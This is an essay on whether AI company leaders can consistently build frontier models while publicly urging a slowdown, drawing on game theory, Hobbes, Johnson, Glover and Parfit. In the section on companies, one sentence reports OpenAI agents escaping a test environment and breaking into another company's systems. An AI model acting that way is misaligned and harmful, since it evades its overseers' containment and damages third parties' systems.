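# The Ethics of Building What You Publicly Argue Should Be Stopped

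## The position and the argument behind it

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), but all four companies continued building AI models.

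People have been in this position before. Some of the physicists who built the first nuclear weapons campaigned against them, and some arms manufacturers spoke for peace. In each case, people publicly called for a restraint that would bind them too, and kept working in the meantime. Critics see this as hypocrisy or something worse. The usual reply is the conditional defence that the builder is right to continue because others will build the thing anyway, and would stop if the others did. This defence combines several claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

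### Why rivals' speed matters

A developer (any company, laboratory or state that builds the technology) is racing when it works at or near full speed because its rivals do, whether or not its leaders like the speed. A company whose product falls behind loses customers, and with them the money for the next product. A government fears what a hostile state would do with better technology. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the worry that an AI laboratory or country that slows alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives another reason to want the lead, which is that a leading company can pull the others more strongly towards safer practice. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

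Developers who race to build AI give up some safety for speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas), treat the willingness to make this trade for a competitive advantage as part of what racing is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that developers who race have reason to hide their work, which leaves the public with less information when it debates the risks.

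A developer's restraint can be unilateral, meaning that it slows or stops regardless of what the others do, or coordinated, meaning that all the main developers slow or stop together under an agreement or a law. A developer that holds back alone gives up its competitive position, while developers that hold back together roughly keep theirs and gain time. Anthropic's plans of November 2026 included both kinds of restraint. Amodei proposed that every company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. On its own, Anthropic would try a wait of 14 days, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

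A developer that holds back alone may lose less than builders fear. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day it announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The rise suggests that investors did not object to the delay, but it is weak evidence, since it reflects one morning's trading in a company that had gone public earlier that month. A developer also influences how fast its rivals move. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes the other side more likely to race.

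### The argument in six premises

Written out in full, the conditional defence runs like this:

1. It would be best if everyone stopped.
2. Others will not stop now.
3. My stopping alone would change little, or would make things worse.
4. My taking part does some good.
5. Taking part is not wrong in itself.
6. My call for restraint is sincere and useful.

Therefore I may go on building while I call for everyone to stop.

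Any one of these six premises can fail even if the other five hold, so a builder who proves that rivals will carry on has established only premise 2.

Amodei has given the fullest recent statement by a builder, and he rejects the first premise as it stands. He writes in Part 2 that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". A stop could be infeasible because others won't agree to it and still be the best outcome, but if it is undesirable, it would be a mistake even with everyone's agreement. Amodei believes both, because he expects great benefits from AI and thinks that people can build it safely. His version of premise 1 is therefore that it would be best if everyone *slowed*.

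He is entitled to make that change, but he must then apply it to the later premises. Premise 2 must now be that others will not slow. That is harder to defend about American rivals, whose leaders endorsed slowing on the same Saturday, although an endorsement does not commit them to doing it. It is easier to defend about China, where, as Berkowitz notes, nobody was having a similar moment of doubt. The American government has used the same premise to argue against a full pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," a Treasury official says in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

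Premise 3 combines the claim that stopping alone is futile, because rivals continue the work, with the claim that it does harm, because the developers who remain are the careless ones. Anthropic made the second claim in June 2026, when it warned that unilateral slowdowns could backfire if less cautious actors kept advancing, as reported in The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). Whether a slowdown would backfire depends on its length. In his September essay, Amodei argued that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones, because the Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed by more. A slowdown shorter than that lead would not have this particular effect, so Premise 3 might be true of a two-year halt but not of a two-month one.

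One can also accept that rivals are racing and still reject premise 3. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary. But he thinks stopping before the agreement would change a good deal, because it would buy time and show China that the United States is serious.

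Amodei relies most on premise 4. He describes a "race to the top," in which a careful company shows that safe practice is compatible with commercial success, and competition then pushes the others to copy it. In his example from hiring, many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He claims that through such effects Anthropic can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist.

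If the hiring story is accurate, it shows that taking part does *some* good. That is all premise 4 states, but the conclusion also needs the good to outweigh the harm of adding one more strong competitor. Mowshowitz (2026) presses this point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writing that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in order to race to the top, and so draws others into both races. He also notes that Amodei concedes in his footnotes that a company can exert the same upward pull, less powerfully, without being the leader. If so, premise 4 may justify having a careful company in the field without justifying having it at the front.

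Premise 5 is different because no forecast about rivals could settle it. A doctor might be certain that an execution will take place and that the prisoner will suffer less with a doctor present, and still refuse to attend. Someone who sees building a dangerous technology the same way can accept every earlier premise and still refuse to build it. Amodei answers that people can build AI safely, and adds in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Read strictly, this promise is surprising because it does not depend on what anyone else does. If AI turned out to be impossible to build safely, Anthropic would leave the race even if authoritarian states kept building it and the usual reasons for staying were as strong as ever. So Amodei too seems to think that some kinds of building are wrong whoever else is doing them, unless he means that staying in the race would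 no longer do any good at that point.

Without premise 6, the list would be a defence of building in silence. A builder who also speaks has to answer for whether the speech is sincere and whether it is useful. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days before its June warning. The timing suggests a motive to look responsible, but the company may also believe what it says. Sincerity doesn't settle whether the speech is useful, since a call made for bad reasons can still persuade a legislature and a sincere one may persuade nobody.

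### Four different demands

"AI companies want a pause" can mean at least four things, and coverage of Anthropic's June document, *When AI Builds Itself*, shows how easily they are confused. According to the headline of Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, the company wants a pause. The Irish Times reported that the company wanted a plan for one, in case society struggles to manage the technology. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the company wanted laboratories, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin to build their own successors. The first report, unlike the third, would lead a reader to expect Anthropic to stop work.

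Most people who ask for AI development to stop now are not builders. Sanders (2026), a US senator, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their companies were losing control of the technology, and has pushed to force a pause and to outlaw the most advanced AI. Lifland wants research and development to pause as soon as possible. If China refused a deal, he would let it resume, but as slowly as the race allows. A builder who made this demand would violate it by continuing to build.

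A builder who argues that building should stop can turn that demand into a conditional pledge, a public promise to stop if named others stop too. Altman came close in September 2026, when he talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, though discussing a pause is not the same as promising one. A builder who makes the pledge does not break it by building while the rivals build. Nobody can observe in advance whether the builder would stop if they did.

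**Create the option to stop.** In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of automated AI development. Fortune (2026) described these as tools to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary". The signatories did not say that a slowdown was already necessary. Someone can support creating the option to stop and keep building AI without contradiction, although it is fair to ask how much of their own effort goes into creating that option.

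In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) demands that companies slow down, but is explicit that "pacing does not mean halting." Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

The tension between what a builder says and what it does is greatest when it calls for stopping now and least when it calls for slowing down, because a call to slow down accepts that building will continue. This also makes a slowdown hard to enforce. Anyone can see whether a company has stopped, but judging whether it has slowed down requires knowing how fast it would otherwise have gone, which outsiders do not know and insiders may not know either.

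### States, companies and employees

The conditional defence also changes with who offers it, partly because "the others" are different. For a state, they are rival states; for a company, rival companies at home and abroad; and for an employee, primarily whoever would fill the vacancy.

A state has the most power over the pace. It can bind every company on its territory by law, which removes the domestic half of the problem, and it can negotiate with other states. But it has no authority above it. Regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom inside a country, but, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes, this is much harder beyond its borders.

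Companies cannot bind their rivals, and Amodei says that some of the agreements he proposes would be legally difficult without the government's help. A company can still hold back alone. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observes that the leading AI start-ups could in theory slow their models at any time, but that competition, the pursuit of profit, and a White House that does not want to lose its edge over China stand in the way. OpenAI did pause parts of its development in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. Companies often borrow the state's argument that China will not stop. That is a reason for the United States to be wary of stopping, but it does not justify one American company racing another when a single law could slow both.

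An employee cannot set the pace, but can refuse a task, speak out or resign. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety and later spoke at a protest outside its offices. Most employees are easier to replace than a company is, so the claim that one person leaving would change little is usually most plausible for them. They also contribute less, so they bear less responsibility. But the 1,171 "employees" who signed *Pacing the Frontier* include Amodei himself and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A junior engineer who signs a statement that no company can slow down alone is describing a constraint, while a chief executive who signs it is partly describing a decision. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, seems to have recognized this difference. He signed, and added that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before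 the government gets involved.

### Consistent and defensible

Whether the position is consistent is a separate question from whether it is morally defensible. Suppose a fishing captain campaigns for a catch limit on the whole fleet and keeps fishing until the limit becomes law. This is consistent, because the captain wants a rule for everybody and has never claimed that keeping one boat in harbour would save the fish. It may still be wrong to keep fishing if the stock is close to collapse, or if this one boat takes a tenth of the catch. Conversely, a researcher who declares that nobody should spend another hour in the laboratory, then goes in the next morning to repair a dangerous fault, has contradicted the declaration but may well have done the right thing.

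On the evening of 12 September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in their own favour. Sacks doubts that the companies are sincere. Whether or not they are, Mowshowitz thinks the standard Anthropic is pulling others up to is still woefully inadequate. A six-week delay partly meets Sacks's dare, but it leaves open whether a careful leading company makes its competitors go faster.

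## Wanting everyone to stop while not stopping: is it consistent?

A fishing captain who campaigns for a catch limit but keeps fishing would rather the whole fleet hold back than the whole fleet overfish, but would also rather overfish with everyone else than be the only one to hold back. These preferences are consistent, but they leave open what the captain would do if the rest of the fleet held back. Builders who publicly call for everyone to stop can likewise differ completely on whether they would stop if everyone else did. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes these differences exact.

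### Three rankings of the same four outcomes

Take two developers, A and B, each of which either stops or goes on building. The numbers below show how much A values each outcome, and B's position is the mirror image. In an *assurance game*, each side prefers to stop if the other stops, and to build if the other builds:

| Assurance game: value to A | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 4 | 1 |
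| A builds | 3 | 2 |

A wants to do whatever B does, but usually has to decide without knowing what that is. If B stops with probability p, then on average stopping is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p to A, and building is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. These are equal when p is one half, so A is right to build while it thinks B will probably build, and should stop once the chance that B stops exceeds one half.

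The threshold depends on the numbers in the table. If stopping alone were a disaster, worth −8 instead of 1, A would need to be about 91% sure that B would stop. Having more rivals also raises the threshold. Suppose A has five rivals that decide independently, and any one of them can spoil the pause. For an even chance that all five stop, A must be about 87% sure that each will. A developer can therefore sincerely want a general stop, think each rival is likely to stop, and still have reason to build.

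All this assumes that both sides choose at the same time. If B can see A stop, and B shares A's preferences, B's best reply is to stop too, since that gives it 4 instead of 3. A then does best by stopping first. A developer that says its rivals also want a general stop has to explain why it doesn't stop first. It might answer that it is unsure what they want, or that they would take too long to respond. "They are still building" is a poor answer, because in this game B may be building only because A is.

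In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does best by building whatever the other does, though both prefer that both stop. Compared with the assurance game, the 3 and the 4 change places:

| Prisoner's dilemma: value to A | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3 | 1 |
| A builds | 4 | 2 |

Stopping is now worth 1 + 2p to A, and building is worth 2 + 2p. Building is better by 1 whatever the value of p, so A has no reason to stop, however much it trusts B. B reasons the same way, so both build and each gets 2, though each would have gotten 3 if both had stopped.

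A can coherently ask for a binding law, because a law that stops both developers raises its payoff from 2 to 3. But A can't credibly promise to stop if B does, because once B had stopped, A would get 3 for keeping its word and 4 for breaking it. A law can change that choice by fining a developer that builds. The fine must be over 1 if inspectors always catch the developer, and over 2 if they catch it half the time. The voluntary pause that Altman discussed with OpenAI's staff could hold among developers in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would collapse unless something punished those who left it.

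Some developers would rather race than have everyone stop, because they expect to win or think the danger is small. With one rival, such a developer might value building alone at 4, both building at 3, both stopping at 2 and stopping alone at 1. A law that stopped both would leave it worse off than if both kept building, so it is insincere when it publicly calls for everyone to stop.

Outsiders cannot tell these developers apart by what they say. All of them build while their rivals build, and all would gain if their rivals stopped, whether or not they stopped themselves, so even the insincere one has a motive to call for restraint. They act differently only when there is a real opportunity for restraint.

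Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that whether states do best by racing depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. Critics of a pause often assume that racing is always the better choice. The paper models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each either pause or race towards superintelligence. Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would harm both. If the states consider a catastrophe less serious, racing is the only stable outcome, especially when the two are nearly level. If they consider it more serious, they can be in an assurance game, where a shared pause and a shared race are both stable. A smaller prize for the winner also makes a pause possible in more cases.

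One of their results is awkward for the conditional defence, because a frontrunner that fears catastrophe enough, and is far enough ahead, does best to pause even if the laggard is racing. The 15% comes from surveys of researchers, and a different figure would move the boundary between racing and pausing. Still, if a leading developer describes the danger as grave enough, its own account may imply that it should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

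### What a builder owes before there is an agreement

The tables show what a builder with given preferences has reason to do, but not whether it is entitled to do it. Thomas Hobbes dealt with a similar position in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued in chapter 15 that the laws of nature, which are rules for living in peace, always oblige people to *want* everyone to keep them, but oblige people to act on them only where others will do the same. His reason was that a man who kept all his promises where nobody else did would make himself a prey to others. This follows from a rule in chapter 14, that a man should be willing to give up his right to do as he likes "when others are so too".

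Hobbes attaches conditions to this permission. He says that anyone who breaks the laws despite having enough security that others will keep them is seeking war. He also tells people to work for peace as long as they have any hope of it, so a builder who merely wishes for an agreement does not meet his conditions. Hobbes is excusing people whose restraint would expose them to ruin by others, and it is doubtful that every builder is in that position. A state that fears conquest may qualify, but a company that fears losing customers has a much weaker claim, since bankruptcy hurts its shareholders and staff without killing them.

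Johnson (2003), in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, defends a similar permission with the example of herders who share a pasture. A herder who adds an animal gets all of the benefit and bears only a small share of the damage. A herder who removes one bears the whole loss, and the others may use the spare grass for their own animals. Johnson argues, contrary to what most people think, that a herder has no duty to cut back alone to the level the pasture could bear if everyone did the same. The only reason to cut back is to save the pasture, one herder cannot save it, and nobody has a duty to make a pointless sacrifice. The herders' duty is to work for an agreement that binds them all. Once they have one, each must keep it, even if doing so takes some sacrifice and a few of the others cheat.

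Johnson tests this on a harder case, in which many people each toss a pebble onto a pile that is crushing an innocent person. No single pebble does the harm, and no single thrower can prevent the death, so his reasoning seems to allow throwing. His main answer is that people already agree not to contribute to the death of innocents, while the herders have not yet agreed about grazing. This doesn't help builders much, because an agreement that covers throwing pebbles presumably also covers building a technology that the builder believes may kill people.

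Johnson also excludes from his argument any user large enough to damage the commons alone. A single herder is too small to do that, but one of the few leading AI companies might not be, if its model could do the damage after all the others had stopped. His argument would then not excuse that company. Kahn, in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, accepts Johnson's analysis but thinks that those who contribute to the harm owe more than a general effort for the common good, because their duty to take reasonable precautions requires them to seek a collective solution. On this view, a builder owes more work towards an agreement than a bystander does.

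In 2010, Marion Hourdequin objected to Johnson that people who campaign for collective restraint should also restrain themselves. She argued that integrity requires a person's conduct to fit their political commitments, a position Hedberg (2018) defends in *Climate Change, Moral Integrity, and Obligations to Reduce Individual Greenhouse Gas Emissions*. On this view, a climate campaigner who burns fuel carelessly lacks integrity, and Hedberg compares such a person to a plantation owner who calls for the abolition of slavery but keeps slaves. Hedberg allows exceptions. Al Gore, for example, may tour the country to warn about the climate because the emissions from his travel serve the larger aim.

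A builder would prefer the comparison with Gore. That comparison holds to the extent that building helps the campaign, for instance because legislators listen to a company at the frontier and would ignore one that had left it. Releasing a faster model to win customers fits the comparison less well. The plantation owner, by contrast, wrongs particular people every day, whatever the law says and whatever other owners do. If building wrongs people in the same way, premise 5 of the conditional defence is false and the builder's consistency does not excuse it.

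In *The Possibility of a Joint Communiqué*, Johnson (2011) concedes that individuals should reduce their emissions, but not to the level that would be sustainable if everyone did the same. Their main duty is still to organise, and they owe only the limited reductions that serve it. Anthropic's plans of November 2026 are roughly similar, with a short wait on its own and a much longer one proposed for every company.

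In *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility*, her reply to Johnson, Hourdequin (2011) argues that cutting back unilaterally can do more than he allows. It communicates something to others and can change the structure of the problem, because people who trust others to reciprocate solve such problems more easily. In an assurance game, a visible cut by A raises B's estimate of the probability that A will stop, perhaps past one half, but in a prisoner's dilemma the same cut only makes it easier for B to win.

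The size of the group matters too. Johnson's pessimism about acting alone fits a pasture with so many users that they can signal to one another only by changing how much they graze. A few AI companies can watch one another closely, and their leaders can talk. That makes Johnson's duty to organise easier to fulfil and Hourdequin's visible cuts more likely to work.

### Following the rule one wants for everyone

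Many people would object that a builder should follow the policy it wants every builder to follow, so a builder that wants everyone to stop should stop too.

In a sophisticated version of this objection, the heads of rival companies have similar information and reason in similar ways. A's decision to stop is then evidence that B will stop too, even though it doesn't cause B to do so. Let c be the chance that B makes the same choice as A. In the prisoner's dilemma above, stopping is then worth 3c + 1(1 − c), or 1 + 2c, and building is worth 2c + 4(1 − c), or 4 − 2c. Stopping is better when c is greater than three quarters. The argument is a serious one, though decision theorists disagree about whether A should count this kind of evidence when A cannot influence B.

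The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who moved from a grant-making foundation to Anthropic in late 2025, answers this question in a footnote to *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He points out that some participants in the AI race say they will keep going whatever anyone else does. Their choices do not vary with Anthropic's, so Anthropic learns nothing about them by stopping. He concedes that some decision theories might recommend that Anthropic follow the policy these racers *would* adopt if they had better views, but he finds that less natural.

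This is a good reply to the demand that Anthropic act as though everyone were willing to stop. But it relies on companies' claims that they will race regardless, and a company may say this to discourage its rivals or because it assumes they will race too. The reply also covers only the racers who can't be influenced, and leaves open how to treat the rest.

Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) shows that everyone can do the best thing available given what others are doing, and the result can still be bad for all. Regan imagines two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. If both push, 10 units of good follow. If neither pushes, 6 follow, and if only one does, none. When neither pushes, neither can improve matters alone, so each can truthfully say that he is doing his best in the circumstances, as can two developers that both keep building in an assurance game.

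Regan's rule is to cooperate with whoever is willing. Each agent first finds out who that is, and the willing agents then carry out their best joint plan, treating everyone else's behaviour as fixed. If three AI companies are willing and a fourth is not, the best plan for the three may fall well short of stopping. They might slow down as much as their lead over the fourth allows and press jointly for a law that would bind it. A company that follows Regan's rule can accept Carlsmith's footnote in full, but it cannot cite the fourth company as a reason to race the other two.

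How much this rule achieves depends on how many are willing. In an experiment published in 2001, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr put 44 people into groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens. A token was worth 1 to anyone who kept it, but if they put it into a common project, each of the four members received 0.4. Each contributed token therefore earned the group 1.6 but returned only 0.4 to the contributor. In terms of money, this is a four-person prisoner's dilemma. The participants stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three, knowing that their answers could determine their pay.

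About half the participants gave more when the others gave more. About 30% gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 14% raised their contributions up to a point and then reduced them as the others gave still more. Many people who face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma therefore behave as though they were in an assurance game, which supports Hourdequin. But most of the conditional cooperators gave a little less than the others' average, which would erode cooperation over repeated rounds. And if 30% of people never contribute, a group of three strangers has only about a one-in-three chance of including none of them. The participants were also spending small sums of their own and had no shareholders to answer to.

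### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Companies that care only about profit may still restrain themselves if they have enough to lose. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two such companies would slow down without a government forcing them to.

In their model, each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing flat out), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, so a firm that keeps racing eventually passes it. There is no risk until the more capable firm is above the threshold. Disaster may then strike at any time, at a rate that tends to rise with the firm's distance above the threshold, and it ends *both* firms' profits for good. Until then, each firm's profits grow with its own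 capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

Two firms at the threshold can each race or pace, where pacing means moving at speed g. If both race, each firm's profits grow (1 − g)(α − β) faster than if both pace, because each gains from its own extra speed and loses something to its rival's. If its rival is racing anyway, a firm's profits grow (1 − g)α faster when it races than when it paces, because only its own speed differs. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two quantities with the *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing forever from the threshold as valuable as it is under the real, changing risk. They then look for equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own. The middle column below uses their example values, g = ½, α = 2 and β = 1.

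| Effective hazard | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

When risk is low, both firms earn more if they both race than if they both slow down. They therefore prefer racing to slowing down together, so a call from them for a slowdown would be insincere.

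At middling risk, the firms are in something close to an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9. For every unit of current profit, each firm would earn a total of 0.40 if both paced forever, against about 0.345 if both raced. But if its rival is set on racing, a leader that slows down until the rival catches up earns 0.3396 instead of 0.3448. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to make a profit-maximising firm race. Each firm can truthfully say that it is right to race and that it would prefer both firms to pace, but this doesn't show how to get from one equilibrium to the other.

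When the risk is high, a firm can no longer justify racing on the grounds that its rival is racing. A leader at the threshold gains by pacing for a while, even if its rival never slows, because a period without danger is worth more to it than the part of its lead it gives up. The leader also sets the danger for both firms, much like the user of the commons whom Johnson excluded.

Whether the firms reach the pacing equilibrium depends on where they start. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up costs too much, and the leader keeps racing. That is discouraging for anyone who thinks AI capabilities are already far ahead of safety. The model may be too pessimistic, though, because its firms count only their own lost profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. The model also treats safety progress as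 unaffected by what the firms do, so it can't be used to test a builder's claim that its own work speeds up safety.

Faster safety progress and greater patience among firms both favour pacing. Fudenberg and Koh also show how firms can sustain restraint through a conditional pledge backed by a threat. Each firm paces as long as the other has paced, and races forever after any departure. If the risk is low enough to make the threat of racing believable, the pledge works exactly when both firms do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together.

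### Seeing a breach and answering it in time

The threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. Companies often use their newest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay, L, between building a capability and deploying it where the rival can observe it. A firm that breaks the pledge can race unseen during that delay and build a lead of L(1 − g). If g is one half and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work, and the rival will not make it up by racing once it finds out.

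Joint pacing fails however short the delay if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any delay if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, it can survive only up to a maximum delay. Beyond that, secrecy turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, and joint pacing breaks down even though both firms would still prefer it.

The payoff table for the prisoner's dilemma shows why the delay in detecting a broken pledge matters. Suppose A and B collect those payoffs every month for a year, after each has pledged to stop if the other does. If both keep the pledge, A gets 3 a month, or 36 for the year. If A builds secretly from the start and B notices after k months and resumes building, A gets 4k + 2(12 − k), which is 24 + 2k. That is more than 36 whenever k is greater than 6, so A has good reason to keep the pledge if B would notice in two months,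 but to break it if B would take eight.

Detecting a violation helps only if the other side still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, so the leader has time to find out and respond. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and a secret restart would use all of them. After two years, the follower would need only 5.74 months. Deterring a secret restart then takes more intensive monitoring, and eventually the cost of monitoring exceeds what one of the countries gains from the agreement.

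In Gan's main example, that point comes after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring postpones it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out a voluntary agreement from the first day. Gan calls the calibration illustrative, so no government should plan around the exact figures, and the mechanism matters more. Two countries could each sincerely agree to stop if the other does, keep their word for a year, and then find that neither can safely rely on the agreement, even though neither has cheated or changed its mind. Limiting the growth of computing power would slow this down, so a pledge that covers research but not chips is weaker than it looks.

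A builder that wants its conditional pledge taken seriously can admit outside evaluators before any rival agrees. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models, follow a company's internal progress so that others would notice a breach sooner. A company can do this without stopping work, and it has less reason than a state to worry that inspectors may learn things that help an enemy. If it hides how capable its internal models are while calling for coordinated restraint, it makes that restraint harder to sustain.

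## "Someone else will build it" and "better us than them"

A developer that builds while it waits for an agreement usually argues that someone else would build the technology anyway, so its own work makes nothing worse. It also argues that its work makes things better because it builds more carefully than the others. People often make both claims in one sentence, but the claims are in tension. A company can't make the world safer by being careful if it is so easy to replace that the world would be the same without it. And if its care does change what its rivals do, its speed probably changes what they do too.

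A company could say that it affects how safe the technology is but not how soon it arrives. It would then have to explain why its researchers, money and models influence safety but not speed.

### The weapons scientist and the bandits

The claim that building makes nothing worse is a *no-difference argument*, which holds that an act is not wrong if the same result would follow without it. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such arguments in a 1975 paper that later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that somebody else would do the job if he turned it down.

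Defenders of British arms sales to South Africa argued that someone else would sell the arms if Britain didn't, as arms makers had argued before them. Glover worries that if this excuse works for them, it is hard to find a wrong act it would not excuse, since someone is always willing to be a hired killer or a police torturer. Yet he thinks the argument is very hard to refute for anyone who, like him, judges acts by their consequences.

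Glover distinguishes the argument that someone else will do it from the weaker excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter. Imagine that 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one person's meal. A week later they want to do it again, but some feel guilty. Each bowl holds 100 beans, and nobody would notice losing one. So this time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, and they all leave believing that they have harmed no one. The villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that if a hundred such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each causes a hundredth of it, a rule he calls the principle of divisibility. By the same rule, an AI company that speeds up the field slightly can't treat its contribution as zero.

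This does not answer the weapons scientist, though. If one bandit stays in camp and another man takes his place, the village loses just as many beans, so the bandit's refusal has saved nothing.

Glover replies that the scientist has overlooked some effects of his choice. A scientist who cares about doing good could turn the job down and do something useful that his replacement might never have done. Refusing on principle would also make the research slightly less respectable among his colleagues, an effect that is lost if he takes the job and another applicant is merely disappointed. He could campaign against the research either way, but Glover thinks he would be less effective if he took the job, because people who are not used to subtle reasoning would see him as a hypocrite.

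These side effects don't always settle the matter. Glover imagines a scientist with a large family, little money and almost no chance of other work, whose opinion nobody in the profession cares about. Refusing the job might then do no good. The head of a leading AI company is in nearly the opposite position, with plenty of other work available and an audience that would notice a resignation.

Many people would say that the scientist should refuse whatever the consequences, but Glover rejects such absolute prohibitions, partly because nobody has given a clear rule for deciding which acts to prohibit. A more moderate view considers consequences but also gives weight to whether a bad result comes about through one's own act. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's Nobel lecture, which urged ordinary people to let lies rule the world if they must, but not through them.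 He argues against it because, when refusing makes things worse, the person who refuses keeps clean hands while others suffer. He suspects that people admire those who live by the principle, such as Solzhenitsyn, and wrongly infer that it is correct. Bernard Williams, who imagined a chemist refusing a weapons job that a keener colleague would take, gave more weight to a person's own part in what happens. Glover does grant that Solzhenitsyn's example had effects in Russia that nobody could count, so a public refusal may achieve more than the person refusing can foresee.

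### Counting what an act changes

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has a chapter on errors of this kind, called "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics." The first mistake is to divide the credit for a rescue equally among the rescuers. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people are ready to stand on a platform, which is enough to raise the lift and save them. You could join them as a fifth, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If each rescuer gets an equal share of the credit, joining counts as saving twenty lives and seems better than saving ten. But the miners will live whether or not you join, and the other ten will die if you do. Parfit concludes that you should count only what changes because of your act.

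Builders who use the no-difference argument count only the harms that would not have happened without them, so they must count their benefits the same way. If rivals would have found a safety technique six months later, the company that published it can take credit only for the six months of earlier use, not for all the harm the technique ever prevents.

Judging an act only by the difference it makes can also excuse too much. Suppose X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shot makes a difference given the other, but it is absurd to say that neither person did wrong. Parfit argued in 1984 that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. On that view, two racing developers could both be acting wrongly even if neither could change the outcome by stopping.

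Parfit soon withdrew this solution. *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), a rough draft, argues that we need to consider only the effects of single acts, provided that we judge people by what they had reason to believe. If X and Y agreed beforehand to shoot, each did wrong in agreeing, because each made the other more likely to shoot. If they had no agreement, it matters how sure each was that the other would shoot. Parfit thinks that one ought to refrain if refraining can't make things worse and there is even a slight chance that enough other people will refrain too. Even if a gunman was certain that the other would shoot, Parfit thinks his motive may still deserve blame. *Overdetermination and Obligation* gives intentions a larger role, suggesting that they determine whether such acts are permissible.

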